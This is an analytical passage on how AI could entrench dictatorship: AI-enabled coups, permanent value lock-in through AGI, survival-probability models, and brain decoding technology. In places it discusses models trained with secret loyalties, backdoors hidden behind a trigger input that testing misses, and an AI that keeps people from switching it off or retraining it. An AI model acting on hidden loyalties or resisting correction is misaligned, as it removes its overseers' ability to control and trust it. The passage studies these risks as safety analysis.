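
If each officer in a plot has an independent 5% chance of betraying it, the chance that none of fifty does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If machines reduce the number of officers needed to five, that chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real officers influence one another, and plotters choose whom to approach, but this also favours the small plot, because five trustworthy people are easier to find than fifty.

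Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person. If that model then helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on. An army might then buy thousands of machines without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design that would once have taken a large staff.

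This could also happen in a democracy. Amodei points out that democracies have safeguards against using their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but that a government could get around them with tools that need very few operators.

A ruler would also benefit from automation long before he could do without people. If drones allowed 1,000 men to do the work of 100,000, he could choose the 1,000 from his own relatives and home town, and pay them very well. Ceaușescu had to rely on an army of ordinary conscripts, many of whom had family among the people they were supposed to shoot.

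There are still large practical obstacles. A ruler who wanted to replace soldiers and officials would need machines that can arrest people, search flats and hold streets, as well as watch them. Amodei himself says that the drones in the war in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. The soldiers and officials would also have to help install their replacements, which gives them a reason to stop the ruler while they still can. But they might not see the need, because an army can buy drones one squadron at a time, each for a good military reason, without anyone announcing that soldiers can no longer stop the ruler by refusing orders.

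How developers train the machines also matters a great deal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and independent checks for secret loyalties. An army of machines trained this way would be harder to misuse than a human one. When Xu Qinxian refused an order, the Chinese government was able to replace him with a more obliging general, but it would have no replacement if every copy of an AI system refused. An army of copies that all obeyed, however, would have no one to refuse as Xu did.

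### Foreign armies, strikes and heirs

A totalitarian regime would be harder to defeat from outside if it had much better AI than every other country. Amodei imagines millions or billions of drones, each with its own AI and coordinated by a more powerful system, that could beat any army and follow every citizen. He thinks a lead in AI could grow by itself, because each generation of AI would help design the next.

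A country might deter an AI-enabled conquest by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find the submarines that carry the missiles, manipulate the people who operate them, or attack the satellites that detect a launch. A conqueror might also rely on surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment to retaliate. These possibilities are unproven, and Amodei concedes that deterrence may hold, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on it.

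But a regime does not need to conquer the world to be safe at home. Amodei also considers a world in which several powers have equally good AI, and each represses its own people but cannot defeat the others. Orwell had a similar fear about the atomic bomb. In a newspaper article of October 1945, he argued that cheap, simple weapons like the rifle give ordinary people a chance, while expensive, complicated ones favour despots. He expected a few huge states that could not conquer one another and whose subjects could not rebel. Drones do not fit neatly into either group. They are cheap and have helped Ukraine defend itself against a larger country, but coordinating a million of them requires data centres, which are expensive and complicated.

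A state would weaken internal resistance most by combining surveillance with automated police. If machines searched the flats and guarded the prisoners, a dictator could tolerate many more false alarms. If robots also did the industrial work, he would have less reason to fear strikes, because workers could not put pressure on him by stopping production. In August 1980, striking workers at the Gdańsk shipyard and elsewhere forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government banned it under martial law the following year, but never found a way to make industry work well without the workers' consent, and in 1989 it negotiated with the union.

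If a dictator left an AI system in charge after his death, full supermarkets abroad would not weaken its commitment to the regime unless somebody had built it to care about them. Such a system is close to the succession technology that Caplan feared in 2005, though whether it would keep the same aims for centuries is a separate and difficult question. The ruler would also have to keep his family and ministers from changing its instructions after his death, and they would know this while he was alive.

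### Orwell's answer to Burnham

The American political writer James Burnham predicted in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class and that a few great states would divide the world between them. Orwell borrowed some of this for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but in a 1946 essay on Burnham he rejected the idea that such a system could last. He wrote that the Russian regime would either become democratic or perish, because "slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society" (quoted on Econlib).

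Oddly, three years later Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a novel about a slave state that seems invincible. One reader on Econlib took the 1946 essay as a sign that the last third of the novel was partly a joke at the expense of people like Burnham. Caplan found this hard to believe, though he called the essay the strongest evidence for it he had seen. Another reader noted that the novel's appendix describes the regime's official language in the past tense and in ordinary English, as if both the language and the regime were gone.

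The passage does not explain why slavery had become unstable. The most likely reason is that a modern economy needs skill and initiative, and terror is a poor way of getting them. The Chinese experts Popov describes make a similar point about the Soviet Union's failure to stimulate enthusiasm. Orwell's objection was a good one in 1946, and the Soviet Union did eventually perish, but the objection assumes that the slaves are human. If AI and robots did the work, a ruler would not need anyone's enthusiasm, and the objection would be much weaker. His subjects might be worse off as a result, since a ruler who depends on slave labor has a reason to feed the slaves.

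Orwell also thought, in the same essay, that huge strategic mistakes were most likely in countries where public opinion had no power. His example was Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union while Britain was undefeated and the United States was plainly getting ready to fight. This point does not depend on a regime needing human labour, since an absolute ruler with an army of robots could make the same kind of mistake.

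### What rulers do not hear

Bad information is one reason absolute rulers make such mistakes. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China rapidly, local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the true figure was about 200 million. It took grain from the villages based on such claims, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

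Secrecy caused a related problem in the Soviet Union by keeping the leadership chronically underinformed. In *Secret Leviathan* (2023), the economic historian Mark Harrison describes a state in which nobody was entitled to know anything outside their own area of responsibility. Secret surveillance also taught people to distrust strangers, which made them less willing to cooperate with the state and made the surveillance more expensive.

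AI would help a ruler with much of this. If software could measure the harvest from satellite pictures, he would not have to ask a frightened official about it. He also would not have to send an informer to win anybody's trust. To that extent, the information problem, like Orwell's objection about slavery, is weaker when AI replaces officials.

Finding out what people think is harder. Amodei suggests that a powerful AI might produce a complete list of people who disagree with the government, even if they had never said or done anything to show it. Perhaps it could, but developers would have to train it on what people said and did while they were afraid. The ruler most needs to know what people would do if they stopped being afraid, and there may be no examples of that until it is too late. On 21 December 1989, Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that the people supported him.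 The crowd booed him on live television, and he was executed four days later.

A ruler who punishes people for reporting bad news may also end up with an AI system that reports only good news. The engineers who build and adjust it have the same reasons to please him as Mao's officials did. If they changed it so that its answers never contradicted him, he would have no free press or opposition party to tell him about the change. He could solve this by protecting the engineers and listening to unwelcome answers, but then he would be giving them a freedom that dictators seldom allow.

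### Factions and dissidents

Caplan wrote on Econlib that Orwell "grossly underrated" conflict between factions inside the ruling party, which Caplan expects to destabilise most totalitarian regimes. The Soviet leadership arrested the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria within months of Stalin's death and had him shot. It removed Khrushchev in 1964 without a popular revolt.

Factions get much of their strength from the people who follow them, such as a general's troops or a minister's officials. If those troops and officials were machines that obeyed only the ruler, his colleagues would have little to fight with. But someone would still have to hold the passwords, maintain the data centres and design the next version of the system. A faction that took over these jobs could gain control of all the machines at once. AI could therefore make plots rarer but more decisive when they succeed. Replacing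 the leader in a coup would not necessarily make the regime freer.

Dissidents could use AI too. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology could make it easier to share information that supports resistance. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants democracies to use their better AI to give people in autocracies information channels that their governments cannot block. Dissidents could also download a model and use it to write, translate or find weaknesses in censorship.

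Amodei is nevertheless pessimistic about defences against these tools of autocracy, because he thinks such defences will work only if the defender has AI of comparable power. Dissidents with a few laptops would face a state with data centres, and the state could cut off their electricity. Their best hope would be help from abroad. Besides discouraging the ruler's heirs, freer countries can therefore arm and inform the opposition, a role that Caplan's dilemma leaves out. In a world without freer countries, dissidents would lose that help too.

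### A dictator with AI, and an AI that rules for itself

So far this section has treated AI as a tool. A dictator who wants to rule through it needs machines that can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and that obey him rather than the law or the company that made them. He has to prevent any rival from getting machines as good. He also has to remain the person they obey, which means keeping control of the passwords and preventing any faction from taking his place.

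An AI that ruled for its own ends would need the same abilities but no human master. It would need to have aims its makers did not intend, and to keep people from switching it off or retraining it. Until it controlled enough robots to run power stations and factories, it would also need people to run them, perhaps without knowing whom they were working for. It would have no succession problem in the ordinary sense. It might not want active submission from anyone, in which case it could have total control without being totalitarian.

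The motive behind the first danger certainly exists, since many people have wanted to be dictators. Whether AI systems will come to want power is much more disputed. Guarding against one danger can also worsen the other. An AI that always obeyed its owner would not take power for itself, but it would be exactly what a dictator needs. He would have less use for one that refused some orders on principle, though its makers would have to be sure the principles were right.

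A commenter on an online version of *AI-enabled coups* notes that if someone used AI to seize a country and the AI then handed him power, this would be some evidence that people had learned to control AI. But the commenter also argues that the attempt itself would make it very easy for an AI with other aims to take over. The plotter has to trust his AI systems to seize power, and he cannot easily use people to control them at the same time. If he were wrong to trust them, he would have no soldiers left to send against them.

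## Whether a system of control could last indefinitely

A ruler with obedient machines could make his rule permanent only if his orders stayed the same after his death, the machines kept obeying, and nobody ever became strong enough to stop them. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed argument that all three conditions could be met. It considers what people could build with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

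"AGI and Lock-In," by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It argues only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps hardly anybody would want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. It might also take people a long time after AGI arrives to develop systems that are stable enough.

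### Storing a ruler's values

The argument that a system of control could last indefinitely starts with the claim that people could preserve complicated values exactly. Writing does this badly. The Bible, for example, does not record enough of its writers' views to show what they would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise. An AGI could spend years questioning a regime's founders about difficult cases, and later answer new questions as they would have. A stored copy of a founder's mind might also be able to answer such questions.

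The AGI would be a digital file, which people can copy exactly. A regime that keeps several copies can compare them and repair any random damage. The chance that damage changes most of the copies in the same way falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Keeping the copies on different continents protects them from earthquakes and fires.

Running the AGI is harder than storing it, since a mistake in one step of a calculation can spoil all the later steps. A computer can guard against this by doing each step several times on different pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, which draws on work by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, the amount of hardware needed to keep the overall risk of error constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a billion steps to a billion billion would roughly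 double the hardware.

### Keeping the goals from drifting

The regime would also need an AGI that pursued the goals of the regime's founders. Researchers call this problem alignment, and nobody has solved it yet. An AGI aligned in this sense could make mistakes, but it would never deliberately undermine the regime.

Suppose a ruler has an aligned AI system. Error correction would protect its values from damaged hardware, but not from its own learning. A system that governs has to learn new facts, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, some of those facts could change its values. The concepts in its orders may also stop fitting the world. For example, a ruler might order that power must always stay in his family, but after 500 years he may have thousands of descendants, and the system would have to decide which of them he meant.

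*AGI and Lock-in* suggests keeping an untouched copy of the original AI system and starting it up whenever a hard question arises. The copy would have learned nothing since the founding, so the regime would tell it only what it needed to know about the case. Officials' summaries of the facts could bias its answer, so the regime could start many copies, give them the facts in different orders and let them argue. If their answers depended on the order, their judgement would be unreliable. The regime could also reset systems that do routine work to a tested state every day. Systems that need long experience, such as those doing research, would work under supervisors who had seen less and had to approve every new design.

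In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a world power could use this method to enforce a constitution forever. He compares it to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, whom people could ask what they had meant.

Another safeguard is to let copies vote. Suppose three copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, and the chance of that is

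$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.03\%.$$

A majority vote among three copies of an AI system reduces the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. A regime that asked them one question a day would get a wrong answer about once every nine years. With five copies, it would get one about every 280 years, and with seven, about every 8,000 years.

As with repeated tests for plotters, these figures hold only if the errors are independent. Copies of one system have the same training and blind spots, so an argument that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. If they shared every error, a vote among any number of copies would still be wrong 1% of the time. If only a tenth of each copy's errors came from a flaw that affects all the copies at once, three copies would give a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as with fully independent errors.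 Adding more copies could not bring the rate below 0.1%.

Giving the copies different summaries makes their errors less alike, but it can't remove a flaw they all inherited. A regime could instead use systems of several designs, but their values might then differ slightly from the start. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes a cruder solution, in which the regime keeps the copies away from any argument that would make them disagree or doubt its principles. It could even stop all philosophical inquiry. Incoherent values could then last indefinitely, because the regime would never let anybody discover the incoherence.

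The three authors think it more likely than not that a regime could remove nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. But they admit they can't identify and rule out every source of drift, and they are less sure about alignment and drift than about the rest of their argument.

### Watching everybody else

The remaining premise is that the regime already dominates the world militarily and economically. AGI would do all the work the regime needed, so people could not hurt it by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and its loyal AI systems could far outnumber them.

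In the extreme case, a regime could assign a human-level AI to watch each person. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year, and watching everyone on Earth about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. Two decades at the slowest rate would reduce the annual cost to about $19 trillion, and AGI would probably make the world much richer. The regime could save most of this money by screening people with cheap software and assigning a human-level AI only to those it flagged.

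A regime that kept control through AI might censor less than earlier dictatorships did. If its AI systems were truly loyal, the population could not threaten it, and it would have little reason to care what people said. But if hearing certain arguments might change the AI systems' goals, the regime would have to stop people from inventing or spreading those arguments. Its subjects' freedom of thought could therefore depend on how well its engineers had guarded against such changes.

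### How small the risk of collapse has to be

If a regime has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving for $T$ years is

$$S(T) = e^{-hT},$$

and its average life is $1/h$ years. The Soviet Union lasted about 70 years. If that were the average for such regimes, the yearly risk would be about 1.4%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be $e^{-14.3}$, which is less than one in a million. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.07%, a twentieth of the Soviet figure. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a risk a thousand times smaller still.

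Removing one threat to a regime would not be enough to make it last indefinitely. Suppose foreign attack, internal resistance and failed succession each account for a third of the 1.4% annual chance that a regime ends. An AI that made succession perfectly safe would raise the regime's average life from 70 years to 105, but its chance of lasting a millennium would still be less than one in 10,000. If the AI also ended internal resistance, the average would rise to 210 years and the chance to just under 1%.

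Dictators' deaths may matter less than one would expect. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators presumably lose power in other ways first. This is consistent with Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, because a regime can survive many changes of leader and still change its character because of one of them.

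Natural disasters would hardly change these calculations. Ord estimates the chance that one will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse at about one in 10,000 per century, or an average wait of a million years. A regime of machines would face even less risk, because it could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked out the sun for years.

The formula assumes that a regime never becomes more secure. MacAskill's essay for Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the case in which leaders use each secure period to gain a longer one. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each. Seven periods cover 1,270 years, and the chance of surviving all seven is $0.9^7$, or about 48%. With a constant risk of 10% per decade, the chance of lasting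 that long would be less than two in a million.

If the risk also halves from each period to the next, the chance of never losing power at all is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \cdots \approx 81\%.$$

So a regime can have a good chance of lasting forever without ever being perfectly secure, as long as its risk of collapse keeps falling fast enough. If the risk stops falling at any level above zero, the regime will eventually collapse, though perhaps not for a very long time. No totalitarian regime has lasted long enough to show which would happen. Free institutions could also become more secure in this way. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States might turn out to have created institutions that last, if their country is the first to build superintelligence and AGI then enforces their liberal ideas.

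### Permanence without conquest

*AGI and Lock-in* is about a regime that dominates the world, but Rafferty (2021) argues that tyranny could become universal and permanent without conquest. Nuclear weapons would protect a totalitarian state from invasion. Brain-computer interfaces, which record or stimulate brain activity, might protect it from revolt by letting it detect or prevent disloyal thoughts. Free countries would still occasionally turn into dictatorships, as they do today, and there is no empty territory on which to found new free countries. If dictatorships never became free again, every country would eventually be a dictatorship.

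A simple model makes it easier to see what this argument depends on. Suppose that in each century a free country has a chance $p$ of falling under permanent-seeming control, and a controlled country has a chance $q$ of escaping. If $x_t$ is the share of countries under control in century $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-q)\,x_t + p\,(1-x_t).$$

The share stops changing when as many countries escape as fall, which happens at

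$$x = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

The table shows what happens if every country starts out free and $p$ is 10%.

| Escape rate per century | Controlled after 1,000 years | Controlled after 10,000 years | Controlled in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1% | 63% | 91% | 91% |
| 0 | 65% | 99.997% | 100% |

Whether escape is rare or impossible makes little difference for the first thousand years, but it matters a great deal in the long run. If escape is impossible, every country eventually loses its freedom permanently. With an escape rate of 1% per century, about one country in 11 is free at any time, and every controlled country eventually gets out, although the average wait is 10,000 years.

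A fall rate of 10% per century may be optimistic. It means that free countries last 1,000 years on average, while Rafferty notes that democracies have rarely lasted more than a few centuries. However, most democracies that failed became ordinary dictatorships, and the model counts a country as fallen only if its new rulers have the technology for lasting control and choose to use it.

The model also assumes that the rates never change. If free countries learned from those that fell and halved their risk every century, starting at 10%, the same multiplication as before shows that about 81% would never fall, even if no controlled country ever escaped. Rafferty's conclusion therefore depends on free countries not becoming safer quickly enough. He has some reason to doubt that they would, since governments have often set aside political protections during a crisis.

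Countries' fates are also linked. If ten free countries each have a 10% chance of falling in a given century, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion if their fates are unrelated, and 10% if they always fall together. Freedom can spread too, as it did across Eastern Europe in 1989, but a country that needs help from free neighbours to escape cannot get it once none are left. The model also counts a superpower and a small island equally, though losing the superpower would put everyone else in much more danger.

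In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applies similar reasoning to any society that could lock itself in. He points out that such a society can decide against lock-in and change its mind later, but if it chooses lock-in, even for a few years, it may never get another chance. Given enough time, lock-in would become likely even if people seldom wanted it, unless they found a way to rule it out permanently.

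### Objections

The argument may fail at an early stage because nobody knows how to align AGI. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that a regime would need to solve only an easier version of the problem, because human-level systems would be enough and their values would not have to match the ruler's perfectly. A dominant regime could also forbid anyone to run more powerful unaligned systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. If people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment at all, AI systems that nobody controls will probably end up in charge, and that would not be a return to ordinary politics.

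This reply is weak because the ruler has to become dominant first. While he is competing with rivals, he has no time for slow methods, and he may win with AI systems he has not checked properly. Those systems could then prevent him from replacing them.

Tests could also miss a disloyal system. It might behave perfectly until shown the two prime factors of a particular enormous number, and testers who could not work out those factors could not trigger the bad behaviour. The regime could supervise the system whenever it met such an unusual input, or inspect its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. *AGI and Lock-in* rates it more likely than not that a regime willing to make the necessary sacrifices could eventually build AGI transparent enough for such inspection, but nobody has done so yet.

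A world government could ban new ideas to protect its values without decay becoming a serious problem, because it would have no rivals to fall behind. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses especially high confidence about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. To survive beyond one or two billion years, it would have to make enough progress to leave Earth before the ageing sun made the planet uninhabitable.

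Stagnation is much more dangerous for the separate tyrannies that Rafferty imagines than for a world government, which would have no rivals. If a country fell far enough behind its rivals, its nuclear weapons might no longer deter them. Separate tyrannies would avoid the difficulties of conquest involved in establishing a world government, but they would have to keep up with other countries, and that would expose their AI systems to new ideas that could change the systems' goals.

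New technology has upset many earlier social orders, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such inventions mattered because the competing groups were roughly equal. A regime that already had most of the world's power could use any new invention too, and would be unlikely to lose to a group that had almost none. MacAskill adds that people will eventually run out of important things to invent.

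This answer works less well for computer attacks than for tanks, because a small group can carry out a computer attack without factories. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control a dominant regime would need, because a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one. Copying increases this risk for the same reason that it weakens the majority vote. If every police machine runs the same program, one flaw could disable them all.

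Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Even a government in full control of its own territory can be attacked from outside. He gives three ways this competition might end. Whoever first automated scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in a few months. The great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, perhaps through an enforceable treaty. Or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack.

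MacAskill describes how two countries could enforce a treaty by building all their military and police AI to obey it and inspecting each other's systems to make sure. They would need to understand how AI works internally far better than anyone does now. Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his case that this century could be the most important in history, and says he is far from confident about it. He also warns that continued competition might not leave people free, because beings that do little except work and fight for resources could defeat all others and fill the galaxy.

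Emigration is another difficulty for a regime, because people who left for another star could build up their strength and return. The regime would have to stop them from leaving or settle the available places first. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, gives reasons to think that a star system would be easy to hold. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit targets light years away, while defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. But the same advantages might permanently protect dissidents who reached another star before the regime did.

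The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that aliens could end a lock-in. This possibility is a good reason not to use "forever" literally, but it does not affect whether a regime could last a million years.

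Finally, sceptics can point out that nearly everything in history has eventually changed. MacAskill replies in his Forethought essay that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. He thinks history has been unstable for particular reasons, such as death, new inventions and foreign rivals, which advanced technology could remove. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but it gives no reason to expect that this one will. A roulette ball stops because of friction, and it is disputed whether societies have anything similar.

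### Estimates of the risk

The published estimates refer to different things:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government arises and then lasts at least 1,000 years | Next 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | Roughly the next century | 0.3% |
| *Beyond Existential Risk* | Civilisation enters a state, good or bad, that it is extremely unlikely to leave | This century | At least as likely as extinction |
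| *AGI and Lock-in* | A society stable for a trillion years is possible, leaving aliens aside | None given | More likely than not |

Only Caplan and 80,000 Hours estimate the chance of tyranny. The estimate in *Beyond Existential Risk* would also count a permanent democracy, and *AGI and Lock-in* estimates whether lock-in is feasible at all. In his essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from developments other than human extinction or an AI takeover, but these include good outcomes as well as bad ones.

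Caplan's estimate and that of 80,000 Hours are closer than they look. A risk of 0.3% in every century would add up to about 3% over 1,000 years, compared with Caplan's 5%. But the risk may not be constant, since AI could concentrate much of it in a short period.

80,000 Hours gets its 0.3% estimate by multiplying 25%, 25% and 5%. The last factor is the chance that an attempt at entrenchment succeeds, and 80,000 Hours says the right figure could be much higher or lower than 5%. The overall risk changes in direct proportion to this factor. If the chance of success were 1%, the overall risk would be about 0.06%. At 20% it would be 1.25%, and at 50% about 3.1%.

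The estimate is low partly because it assumes that the rest of the world will resist, so it would be too low if people took it as a reason not to resist. The factor also covers both gaining a decisive advantage over rivals and then entrenching the regime. If Rafferty is right that a nuclear-armed state can entrench itself without such an advantage, the chance of losing one country for good should be higher.

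The 25% chance that somebody tries also seems low. Rulers have often gone to great lengths to make their power or beliefs permanent. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. *AGI and Lock-in* adds a reason why even cautious leaders might try. If AGI made wars and political upheavals happen much faster, they might have to stabilise society just to live out their lives, and keeping it stable for much longer might then take little extra effort.

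More than one ruler might also make the attempt. If the technology existed and four rulers tried to use it, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 19%. Multiplying this by the 25% chance that the technology becomes possible gives 4.6%, about 15 times the original estimate. The attempts would probably not be independent, since a failed one would make everyone else more wary.

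Caplan did not publish a calculation of this kind, but his conditional figures give some idea of what lies behind his 5%. He puts the risk at 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease and at 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only possibilities, his overall estimate would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state within 1,000 years. He also estimates that cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would lower the risk to 3% if parents were free to use it as they liked, and raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

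Caplan's 5% estimate also depends on the future being very different from the past. At the Soviet rate of collapse, a regime would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting 1,000 years, however likely it was to arise. If a world totalitarian government had a 50% chance of lasting that long, his estimate would imply a 10% chance that one will arise. Caplan does not think this should make anyone afraid for their own future, and he wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

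## Reading and altering minds with brain-computer interfaces

Cameras, informers and language models pick up only what people do and say, so somebody has to guess what those people think. Rafferty's fear that every country could become a permanent tyranny without conquest rests on the idea that brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) would make guessing unnecessary.

### Devices that read and devices that stimulate

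Several kinds of device can record brain activity from outside the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap enough for consumer headsets, but the skull blurs the signal. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's tiny magnetic fields and gives a sharper picture than EEG, but the machine fills a room. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows in fine detail where blood flow changes, but these changes lag brain activity by several seconds. Implants avoid these problems by putting electrodes next to the neurons, but they require brain surgery.

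Other devices stimulate the brain. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, which doctors use to treat depression, a coil against the head sends magnetic pulses into the outer brain. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes several centimetres inside the brain and connects them to a pulse generator in the chest. Well over 100,000 people have had this operation, most of them for Parkinson's disease.

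Some implants both read and alter brain activity. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes stimulators for Parkinson's disease that measure a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second and adjust the current within ten milliseconds. These stimulators already use the kind of loop Rafferty worries about, in which a machine detects a brain state and corrects it. But the rhythm they detect is a sign of slow, stiff movement, which is very different from an opinion.

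### Rafferty's argument

Spelled out, Rafferty's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Devices that read the brain will expose dissent that people now manage to hide.
2. Devices that stimulate the brain will let a ruler punish disloyal thoughts as they occur, or stop them from forming.
3. A ruler who imposes both will be much safer, so dictators will impose them, and some who would have settled for obedience will become totalitarian.
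4. The ruler will then no longer have to keep people away from freer countries, because nothing they learn there could make them disloyal.

If this is right, Caplan's dilemma of either isolating successors or risking their disloyalty disappears. Caplan had already listed brain scanning as a danger, but Rafferty points out that he mentioned it only briefly and ignored brain stimulation.

To control people this way, a ruler would need a device that can both read and alter minds, and a way to get it into people's heads. If the device could only read minds, he would still have to deal with every opponent he found.

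### How a decoder learns to read one person

A decoder is software that turns recordings of brain activity into words. Developers can't tell from anatomy alone what a pattern of activity means, because the details differ between brains. They have to record a person's brain activity while that person hears or tries to say known words, so that the software can learn to match the activity to the words.

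Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published the best-known example in 2023. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, as an outside expert told the Science Media Centre. A language model turned the words into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and the software learned how these numbers relate to activity at each point in the brain:

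$$R \approx X\beta.$$

Here each row of $X$ describes the words the person heard around one moment, the matching row of $R$ is the brain's response, and $\beta$ holds the learned weights. To decode a new recording, the program uses a language model to generate many possible continuations of the text. It predicts the brain's response to each one and keeps the continuations whose predicted responses best match the recording.

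The decoder recovers the gist of the language. UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) gives an example in which "I don't have my driver's license yet" became "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoded text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* explains that the exact wording can't be recovered because every word spoken within several seconds affects the same fMRI image. In notes on the work, Matuschak (2023) puts the share of wrong words at 92–94%, but adds that this figure is misleading for a system built to capture meaning.

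The decoder needed a person's cooperation during both training and use. Each person had to lie still and pay attention for hours to train it, and its output was unintelligible when it was run on people who had not done so. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that people could stop the decoder from recovering what they were hearing by naming animals or silently telling a different story. UT Austin therefore answered "No" when asked whether an authoritarian regime could use the decoder on political prisoners without their knowledge.

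The need for cooperation protects people better against secret use than against force, because a person can cooperate without consenting. A prisoner might lie still and listen if the police had threatened his family. Interrogators could test him by playing a story they knew and checking whether the decoder recovered it. If he resisted by thinking about animals during the real questioning, they would not learn his secret, but they would see the output turn to nonsense and might punish him.

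Later work has reduced the training needed for each new person. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) trained decoders on two people and transferred them to a third. The third person only had to watch 70 minutes of silent films that the others had also watched, so that software could match their brain activity. The transferred decoder scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.3 for one trained on ten hours of the person's own data. R&D World describes a converter that adapts the decoder to a new person in about an hour.

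Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, use the same idea to predict how a new person's brain will respond to words. If $\beta_R$ predicts the responses of people the team has already scanned, and $\gamma$ predicts the new person's responses from theirs, then the prediction for the new person is

$$\hat{G} = X\beta_R\gamma.$$

Only $\gamma$ requires data from the new person. In tests on four volunteers, the predictions improved with data from more people and with more data from each of them. But it is unsettled how far other people's data can replace a person's own. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which had 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people, found that recording one person for longer helped more than recording additional people.

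Using silent films raises a problem of consent, because someone who agrees to watch cartoons in a scanner may not realise that the recording could help software decode language. Tang and Huth warn about this and call for new legal protection of mental privacy. They note that their method still needs the person to cooperate during the film session. A hospital under a dictator might get that cooperation by telling patients that the scan was for their health.

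### Typing and inner speech

The technology company Meta has tried to decode typing with MEG. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), 35 volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them while Meta's software, Brain2Qwerty, predicted the letters. It got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Its mistakes suggested it relied largely on brain signals that control the fingers. According to i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences*, it also needed the exact time of every keypress.

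The second version, in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), no longer needs those times and learned from 22,000 sentences. Researchers usually measure such systems by word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

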